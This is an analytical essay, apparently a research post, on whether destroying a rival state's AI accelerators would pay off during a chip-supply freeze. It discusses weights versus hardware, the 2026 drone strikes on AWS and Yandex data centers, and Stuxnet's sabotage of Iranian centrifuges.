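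Older accelerators are already in use, so they are not much of a reserve. PC Gamer reported that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, raised its prices for A100-generation chips during 2025, according to its cofounder. Consumer chips are more often idle. Fortune (2025) describes networks that link unused processors in homes, offices and universities, and suggests that even those in gaming consoles could work. Such networks can be slower than a cluster in one building, so they would probably be more useful for inference than for training a large model.

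A government could also take over chips from commercial users. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its military and intelligence services need 10. An attack destroys 30 units, including all 10 of theirs. The government can requisition 10 of the remaining 70 and resume its most important work once engineers have moved the software and secured the new site. Businesses and consumers bear the loss. The United States could requisition many chips this way, since most of its accelerators belong to a few large companies and do commercial work.

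To stop a rival's military use of AI, an attacker would have to destroy almost everything the rival could requisition, which considerably weakens the case for attacking clusters. But destroying 30 percent might be enough if the goal is to stop a training run that needs most of the country's compute.

AI compute in other countries would help China more than the United States, if China could get access to it. Those countries together have only a quarter as much as the United States, but nearly twice as much as China. American pressure would probably keep much of it from Chinese customers. China could smuggle in more chips, but in a worldwide freeze each one would have to come from someone else's existing stock. Russia has had difficulty replacing the chips that sanctions cut off, even while chips are still being produced.

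Factories with less advanced equipment would also help China more than the United States, at least if the freeze affected only Taiwan. If China has kept its 10 percent share, it will have 4.5 to 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A 30 percent loss would come to about 1.4 million, which would take nearly two years or more to replace at Huawei's 2026 production rate of less than 0.8 million a year. If the United States lost the same share, it would lose about 10 million, far more than factories outside Taiwan could soon replace.

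### Doing more with the chips that remain

Better algorithms could make up for lost hardware by reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. The most cited estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that this requirement halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. At about that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

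Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median of about 10-fold, but its results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range of estimates at 3-fold to 60-fold.

Algorithmic progress might slow in a freeze. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If compute stopped growing, these gains would stop growing too.

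Inference has also become more efficient. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may have come from newer chips with more memory, and a freeze in chip supply would prevent further gains of that kind.

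If the compute needed for a given task falls threefold a year, a state that loses 30 percent of its compute can do as much as before after about four months. If it falls 1.3-fold a year, recovery takes about 16 months. But if the new methods spread, the attacker's chips become more productive by the same factor, and the victim remains 30 percent below where it would have been without the attack. It regains ground on the attacker only if it has better methods that it can keep secret.

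Efficiency gains do more to undermine an attack meant to keep a rival below a fixed compute threshold. In the earlier example, A needed 50 units to train a decisive model, but the exchange of attacks left A with 30 and B with 10. If the requirement falls threefold a year, A's 30 units will be enough in less than six months, and B's 10 units about a year later. B will have lost half its own compute to delay A by a few months. *The Closing Window* warns that small clusters, or conceivably even a single consumer GPU, could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Destroying a rival's large clusters would then no longer prevent it from training one.

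### How long a freeze could last

The time it takes to restore chip production sets a rough limit on how long a loss would last. A Georgetown University study of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 found an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production, according to TrendForce. The average was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States.

Recent American projects have taken longer. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* lists 38 months to build a fab in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, using figures from the construction company Exyte that include design and permits. It attributes the American delays to permits and to crews not working around the clock. In an emergency, a government could waive permits and pay for night shifts, so a wartime fab might take closer to two years than three.

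Equipment makes up more than 80 percent of a fab's capital cost, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, and Semiconductor Digest reports that a large fab can hold 2,000 machines. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, chipmakers everywhere would order replacement machines from the same few toolmakers at once. Engineers would then have to adjust each process until enough of the chips worked, and many of the people who know how to do this might be unreachable. SemiAnalysis reports that 87 percent of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees and over 90 percent of its capacity are in Taiwan.

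Packaging could recover sooner, because a packaging line needs a simpler building than a fab. With an urgent effort, the United States might therefore get a small supply of new accelerators within one or two years by combining processors made in Arizona with South Korean memory. Replacing a large part of Taiwan's output would more likely take four or five years, and longer if the toolmakers or TSMC's engineers were also unavailable.

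How long the installed chips stayed irreplaceable would depend on what had stopped the supply. After a blockade that left the fabs intact, deliveries could resume within months. If the fabs were destroyed, a large loss of American compute would probably last at least three years. By the earlier measure, which adds up the missing share of compute over time, a complete three-year freeze would make an attack about three and a half times as valuable as it would be with normal deliveries.

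## Do trained model weights decide more than the hardware does?

A state that lost its accelerators and could not replace them for three years would still have its trained models. An alternative view is that AI power comes mainly from having the best model. If so, the state would keep its position as long as it kept its model files, even if its data centers were destroyed.

Wildeford and Delaney come close to this view in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They point out that a company could move a training run to another site after a strike, and that a rival could steal today's models because they are files. But if weights are that easy to copy, they are a poor basis for a lasting lead.

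### Why weights are hard to destroy

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single ordinary drive. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, would still fit on one large drive. The owner can make another copy that works equally well at almost no cost, so an attacker who wanted to deprive the owner of the model would have to find and destroy every copy.

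Each extra backup is another copy that a spy could steal. The owner can encrypt the copies and keep the key elsewhere, but then losing the key means losing the model. A company in peacetime probably worries more about theft than about losing the model, while a state that expects missiles has the opposite priority.

An attacker might also spoil weights without deleting them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States no longer trusted its own models with military work. The owner can restore a clean backup if the tampering came after training, but if it came during training, every backup has the same flaw and the owner may have to retrain the model. Retraining takes accelerators, so a state that had lost many of them would find it harder to recover.

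### What the surviving chips can still do

Running a model requires loading all its weights into the memory of accelerators. Suppose each accelerator has 192 gigabytes. Six could barely hold the trillion-weight model, but it also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so eight is more realistic. A state with a million such accelerators could then run at most 125,000 copies at once. If an attack destroyed half the accelerators, the state could still run 62,500 copies, each as capable as before.

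AI workers would outnumber copies, because one copy can handle many tasks at once. If each copy handled 40 tasks, the state would have five million AI workers before the attack and two and a half million after. It could drop its least important tasks first, so it would probably lose less than half the value.

It could also keep all five million workers and let each reason for half as long. Recent models do better on hard problems when they reason at length before answering, which takes more inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that multiplying the inference compute used on a task by ten can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by three to ten. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

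If that exchange rate also holds for small changes, halving a model's reasoning time would hurt its performance about as much as training it with 30 to 50 percent less compute. Between 2020 and 2024, pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year, fast enough to make up that difference in two and a half to five months. The rival view is therefore slightly wrong about quality, because an attack on hardware could make each worker modestly worse if the state chose to spread its remaining chips thinly.

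The state could also divide its remaining chips unevenly among problems. Ord notes that a user can use a thousand times as much inference compute on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one, and that long reasoning helps most when a solution is easy to check. A government with half its chips left could still give its most important problems as much reasoning as would help.

But future models may need far more inference compute for each task. Ord calculates that if a new model needed a hundred times as much, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. The five million workers in the example would become 50,000. A government might then have too few workers for all its important work, and losing half of them would hurt much more.

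### Experiments and the next model

Running finished models, known as inference, takes only part of a leading company's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a larger share for research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference.

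Most research compute goes to finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs of released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the calculations was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

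If OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 as it had before, final training runs took only about 5 percent of it. A company with a similar split could lose half its accelerators and still train a model as large as its last one, as long as enough of the surviving machines could work together. It would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as all of China had. Epoch AI estimates that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

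An attack would therefore do more to slow the search for better models than to prevent the training of another one. How much it would slow the search depends on whether research is limited more by ideas or by the compute to test them. Epoch AI has looked at this question for companies with little compute. Scarcity pushes them to be efficient and try risky ideas, which is how the Chinese company DeepSeek developed important new methods. But researchers may have to try a method at large scale to learn whether it works there, which favors whoever has the most chips.

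AI systems that can do AI research would make ideas easier to produce and experiments relatively scarcer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of such a system. If each copy needed eight accelerators, together they would occupy 80,000 of the million in the example. With the weights, the state could still run every copy after losing half a million accelerators, but it would have 420,000 left for experiments and everything else, down from 920,000.

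Companies with excellent weights act as if they also need more computing power. Forlini (2026) writes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's success depends on getting more of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is only indirect evidence about states, because much of the spending will serve paying customers, and a company in a growing market has to keep up with its competitors' purchases, which a freeze would stop. But as You notes, companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute, so the best weights at the start of a freeze would not remain the best for long.

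### How rivals come to have similar weights

Theft would equalize rivals' models more completely than any other method, because a stolen file is an exact copy. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model today if it wanted to, though they say AI could change this by improving either cyberattacks or defenses. But if the owner trains a better model six months later, the thief has to steal again or develop the stolen model further to keep up.

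A company can also give its weights away. Anyone with enough accelerators can then run the model, and the owner cannot take it back. Chinese companies have released several of the strongest of these open-weight models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and other tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir in January 2025, but according to the paper, no one used it for economically valuable work.

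In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which takes a great many queries but no access to the original weights. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A distilled model is usually a weaker imitation of the original, and training it still takes accelerators. But if a leader uses most of its research compute to find out what works, a follower who can learn this from the leader's model may avoid much of that research. MiniMax's larger share of compute for final training runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, so the evidence from company accounts is weak.

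By 2026, the best open-weight models were months behind the best closed models, whose weights are kept secret. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

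These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones. The comparisons also leave out models that companies keep for their own use. Even so, a ten-month lag is short compared with a freeze that could last three years.

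### Why similar weights make chips matter more

Take the search for code-breaking methods again, and suppose that an attempt uses the same amount of compute in either of two rival states. State A makes *N*<sub>A</sub> attempts a day and each succeeds with a small probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, while state B makes *N*<sub>B</sub> attempts that succeed with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. A's expected number of successes, divided by B's, is

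(*N*<sub>A</sub> / *N*<sub>B</sub>) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> / *p*<sub>B</sub>).

The number of attempts depends on hardware, and each attempt's chance of success depends mainly on the weights. Suppose A has seven times as many chips as B, the same ratio as between the United States and China. If A's model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and B's once in ten thousand, A finds 70 methods for every one that B finds.

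If B destroys half of A's chips, A's advantage falls from 70 to 35, and B is still far behind. If B steals A's weights instead, the advantage falls to 7. B would have to destroy 90 percent of A's chips to get the same result. Theft is also much less likely to start a war. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior.

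A sensible rival would therefore try to steal the weights first. But once it had them, the entire remaining gap would come from hardware. Destroying half of A's chips would then cut A's advantage from 7 to 3.5, which might bring B within reach of A and, as in other contests, make sabotage more tempting.

Delaney says China might never attack American AI projects, in part because it could keep stealing American models. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the MAIM proposal wrote that stealing weights is arguably itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

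Whether stealing the weights would be enough depends on how dangerous the remaining hardware gap looks. Delaney concedes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has so much less compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* makes the same argument about models that need a lot of inference. A state could steal such a model and still lose to a rival with more chips and electricity to run it.

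RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that total computing capacity would remain the real American advantage. The prediction was early, judging by how far the best Chinese open models still lagged in 2026, but the argument does not depend on the date. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals both trained weights and research secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028 for lack of compute. The scenario assumes that a lack of compute would keep China behind, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it.

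Hendrycks and colleagues treat a state's power as depending on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. This seems more accurate than the view that weights alone decide, because better weights multiply what each chip can accomplish. They therefore make up for a shortage of chips only while the other side lacks those weights.

### When weights decide and when hardware does

Weights matter more than hardware when state A's model can do a few very valuable tasks that state B's model cannot do at all. If B's chance of success is zero, B gains nothing from having more chips. Destroying A's chips would not help B much either, because if an attack destroyed 99 percent of A's million accelerators, the remaining 10,000 could still run 1,250 copies of the trillion-weight model.

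Some military and intelligence work may depend more on a model's weights than on how much hardware runs it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each. A large country could still run that much computing after any plausible strike on its data centers. But GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so this ability gives no state a lasting advantage over another. Weights could decide a long contest only if their owner kept them secret and rivals failed to develop anything similar.

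Hardware matters more than trained weights when both sides have similar models and the work comes in large quantities, such as writing software for a whole economy or searching millions of satellite images. A state with half as many chips gets roughly half as much of this work done, and keeping its weights secure does not make up the difference.

A state racing to build the next model needs good existing models to do the research and plenty of accelerators to test the results, and losing either slows it down. Chips would matter more the longer a freeze lasted. For the first few months, a state with a clearly better model might keep its lead after losing many of its chips. Over three years, its rivals would probably match that model by theft, imitation or their own work, and its position would depend on how many chips it still had to run and improve its models.

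## What happened when data centers were struck in 2026?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers in 2026. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and many other services, but outsiders have found it hard to tell how many accelerators the attacks destroyed, if any. The calculations so far, by contrast, assumed that an attack destroys a known share of a rival's accelerators, such as 30 percent.

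Ukraine's strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex are the closest test of the argument so far, because sanctions had already cut Russia off from most advanced chips. However, getting ahead in AI was not a reported motive for any of the attacks.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at neighboring states and American bases. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone struck near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. No country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*.

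AWS divides each region into physically separate availability zones with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, customers who have spread their work across several can keep running. But the drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. People across the region had trouble using banking, payment and delivery apps.

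The explosions damaged the data centers and started fires. Firefighters shut off the power and the backup generators while they worked, and water used on the fires damaged more equipment. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an early assessment from a Washington think tank, describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

AWS warned within days that recovery would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). More attacks then delayed it. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and a drone reportedly struck an Amazon data center there on April 1. The whole region went offline in April after losing a second zone. Iranian state media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran's own data centers were also hit. On March 11, a missile apparently fired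 by American or Israeli forces struck one in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

On September 15, AWS announced that some of the losses were permanent. Markovic (2026) quotes its two statements in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS could not restore data and resources, such as virtual servers and databases, that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. The Bahrain statement covers an entire region with several zones, although some news reports describe the losses as two data centers. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

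Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

AWS described its losses as data and services, without giving a number of chips, so the Gulf strikes reveal little about how well accelerators survive a drone attack. A chip shortage probably wasn't the main obstacle to recovery, since Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*) and could presumably have found enough hardware for a few damaged sites. Buildings and power equipment also take time to replace, and a company has little reason to hurry new machines into a place that may be attacked again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if the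 fighting resumed, and that the UAE's plans for a giant AI campus are reportedly under review.

### Why Iran attacked data centers

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS declined to comment. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence work, but no one has shown publicly that the military used these data centers.

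Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by legal scholars, questions Iran's explanation because it is unclear how blowing up a data center would reveal what the military used it for. The United States also generally requires cloud contractors to keep government data on American territory or bases, unless an official authorizes an exception. The analysis does not rule out military use, since armed forces want short delays when they use AI in fast-moving operations and so have a reason to run models nearby. It also notes that the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else.

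The British defense think tank RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, but highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, and perhaps also to harm military computing or make ordinary people feel the war when their payments failed.

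The Georgia Tech article offers a simpler possible explanation, which is that Iran hit data centers because they were easy targets. They are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Iran had launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and only a small share of those that got through to civilian targets struck data centers. Others hit airports and hotels.

The economic explanation seems the most convincing because it holds even if Iran didn't know what was running inside the buildings. A state that wanted to reduce its enemy's AI compute would need to know that, and would have had little reason to choose targets in the Gulf, since most American accelerators are in the United States.

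### Russia and Ukraine

Russian forces stepped up their attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*). Ukraine's digital ministry said attacks on September 23 disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Nelon, 2026, *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*).

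Backups made a large difference to whether services stayed online after a strike. On September 25, Russia damaged a Datagroup data center in Kyiv, but the company said all its services kept running from other sites. A day later, a strike forced another company, Cosmonova, to shut down a data center, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both attacks.

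Russia's Defense Ministry said it had also struck data centers of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar because they provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026).

In October, Ukraine struck five data centers in Russia. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) gives the dates, and The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) describes the state of the Yandex sites.

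| Date | Place | Owner or main user | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules offline |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Damage unclear |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Damage unclear |

Sberbank and VKontakte disclosed little about the damage. Fortune describes the Sberbank site as a data center and AI hub, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that it was still under construction. If so, it may have held few chips.

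Yandex, often called Russia's Google, also runs a cloud that many other companies use. The strikes interrupted its taxi, food delivery, payment, email and voice assistant services, along with the websites and apps of banks, shops and news organizations. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. The Insider found disruption in at least six countries.

Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six main data centers and moving its work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. This is sensible protection against accidents, which seldom happen at several sites at once. If each site had a 1 percent chance of failing in any given week, independently of the others, Yandex could expect to lose three in the same week about once in a thousand years, but Ukraine knocked out three in four days. AWS had a similar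 problem in Bahrain, where the damage affected more zones than its design could handle.

*Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, November 2026) cites an estimate that the sites Ukraine hit held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. The estimate comes from an October 12 article, published before the strikes on Sberbank and VKontakte, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. It also measures the sites' capacity, not how much of it Ukraine destroyed. The share of Russia's AI compute that was lost could have been much higher or lower than 11 percent, because accelerators are not spread evenly across data centers.

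### What Yandex recovered

Yandex gradually restored its consumer services within days, although some still had problems. Its cloud was still in emergency mode on October 12, and the company sent customers to three competitors for extra capacity. Most services were working again a month later. On October 29, Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

On November 10, Yandex said that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost. The lost data had been on badly damaged equipment and belonged to customers who had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools did not lose any data.

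No one outside the company knows how much data this was. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates about 100,000 terabytes, based on a company report about the previous year. That would be right if Yandex's cloud lost 2.84 percent of all its data. The Moscow Times describes the percentages as shares of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) reports that Yandex did not explain how it calculated the percentages.

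Forecasts for replacing the hardware ranged from months to years. A source in the Russian computer industry told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months. Others in the industry thought it would be nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026, and they expected prices to rise as other cloud companies also bought more equipment. These estimates were for server equipment in general, and specialists who considered Yandex's Nvidia chips separately thought replacing them could take years.

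### Did the accelerators survive?

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which were all at sites that Ukraine attacked. They use Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia could not easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The machines are small by current standards. The Insider puts their combined speed at 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 million billion calculations a second. If this refers to the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, the machines contain about 2,600 to 4,000 A100s. That is roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

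On October 15, the science news outlet T-invariant published interviews with four computing specialists who were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They argued that a strike could damage even machines that neither the drone nor the fire reached, because soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit the closely spaced wiring on a modern circuit board. Other products of a fire can corrode the metal. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), a translation of the T-invariant article, reports that cleaning could take months and warns that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

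Yandex contradicted this forecast on October 26, saying that the strikes had not damaged any of the three supercomputers and that it had moved them to new sites and was setting them up again. According to a source close to the company, the three machines work independently, so Yandex could put them in different places. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports both statements.

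Yandex is probably right that most of the hardware survived, because its engineers could examine the machines and the specialists who predicted damage could not. But its statement is not independent evidence, since the company had good reasons to reassure customers and investors. Meduza's November 10 report repeated that Yandex had moved the supercomputers and added nothing about their condition. Corrosion can also act slowly, so machines that worked in October might break down more often later. A new speed test, or a large model trained on the machines, would be better evidence than a press statement.

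Ukraine presumably has the same difficulty, because satellite images can show a burned roof but not whether the circuit boards underneath still work. Yandex has since opened cloud zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. This makes its computing even harder to observe.

### What this means for an attack during a freeze

If Yandex's account is accurate, attackers could easily overestimate what they gain by striking a cluster. Suppose a freeze lasts three years. If an attack at the start destroys a cluster, its owner loses 36 months of computing. If the owner can move every accelerator to a new site and restart them after two months, the loss is only two months. If a tenth of the accelerators are beyond repair, the loss rises to about five and a half months, which is still less than a sixth of what the attacker may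 have expected.

Such a mistake could leave the attacker worse off. In the earlier example, state A had 60 units of compute and state B had 20. Suppose B hits data centers that hold half of A's stock and believes it has cut A to 30 units, but A rescues two-thirds of the accelerators inside. A then has 50 units. If A retaliates and destroys half of B's stock, A's lead grows from 3:1 to 5:1. B could try to avoid this by striking the same sites repeatedly until it was sure that nothing inside still worked, but that would take more weapons and give A more reason to escalate.

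Larger clusters are harder to move. Yandex apparently found space elsewhere for a few thousand old chips in about two weeks, though it had not yet finished setting them up. A leading American company might have to move 100,000 accelerators that each use much more power, and it would need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. If chip supply were frozen, some data centers built for chips that never arrived might have room. Otherwise the owner could split the accelerators among several smaller sites and use them mainly for inference.

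But if the specialists are right that soot can ruin accelerators throughout a building, a small attack could destroy far more of them than its explosives reach. The Yandex strikes do not rule this out for other buildings and fires. The share of chips that survives an attack may therefore vary widely between sites, which makes the gain from an attack harder to predict, even for a state with excellent intelligence.

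Russia's situation also differed from a worldwide freeze because factories elsewhere kept producing advanced chips, although sanctions made them scarce and expensive in Russia. The Insider reports that Yandex was expected to look for equipment abroad. Replacement would therefore likely take longer than six months in a worldwide freeze.

A shortage of replacement chips might make the strikes' harm to Russian AI last, but it does not appear to be why Ukraine carried them out. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. They also fit a wider campaign of economic pressure, in which Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and the warehouses of Russia's largest online retailers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, although others soon disputed this.

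Russia was already far behind in AI before the strikes. A Kremlin-aligned university put the lag at three to five years. Mikhail Klimarev, the head of a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have almost no effect on global AI competition. A government that thought it might lose a decisive lead could respond very differently from Russia, and one that hoped to prevent such a lead might accept much greater risks than Ukraine did.

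The exchange offers some support for the earlier calculation that a state gains from trading attacks only if a larger share of its rival's stock is exposed than of its own. Russia began this round of strikes on data centers, but it may have had more to lose. Ukraine had stored critical data in other European countries, while Russian policy required companies to keep data at home, and much of the Russian internet depended on a single company with six main sites. There is no figure for Ukraine's losses comparable to the 11 percent for Russia, so it is not certain which side gained.

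## What does the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges show?

The strikes on data centers in 2026 are too recent to show how long the loss of scarce machines holds a state back. Iran's uranium program provides a longer record. From about 2007, attackers, whom most analysts identify as Israel and the United States, damaged Iran's centrifuges with malicious software, explosions, a power failure and finally bombs. Until 2025, Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost and added more. The bombing of June 2025 then destroyed nearly all its installed centrifuges, along with workshops that could have replaced them, and there is no public evidence that Iran has enriched uranium since. But much of its enriched uranium probably survived.

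### Why Iran needed thousands of centrifuges

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. To enrich uranium, or raise this share, a plant first turns it into a gas. A centrifuge then spins the gas in a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235.

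One centrifuge processes little gas and enriches it only slightly, so engineers connect many centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage passes richer gas forward and poorer gas back. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, Iran's cascades each had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages until 2012. A serious enrichment program needs dozens of cascades.

Iran's standard machine, the IR-1, was an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on. Langner estimates that these machines did at most half the work they could in theory. They also broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, put normal failures at up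 to 10 percent a year.

The materials were scarce because exporting countries restricted their sale. The rotor needs high-strength aluminum and an unusually strong steel, and the motor needs special electronics. Iran bought some of these goods through smugglers. It could also import less restricted components and assemble the electronics itself, according to *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has followed Iran's program for decades.

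Iran had plenty of finished centrifuges. Khan's network supplied only about 500, according to Iran and Pakistan, and Iran learned to make the rest faster than they broke. By Langner's count, it was running about 4,000 in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 ready for use. Iran's position was closer to China's in chips than to that of the United States, because it had inferior machines and depended on foreign inputs but controlled its own production.

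### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet was malicious software that interfered with the control systems of the enrichment plant at Natanz. It had two main versions, one in circulation by 2007 and a simpler one from 2009. Both put extra stress on the centrifuges' rotors so that they would break early. During attacks by the first version, operators saw recordings of normal readings on their screens.

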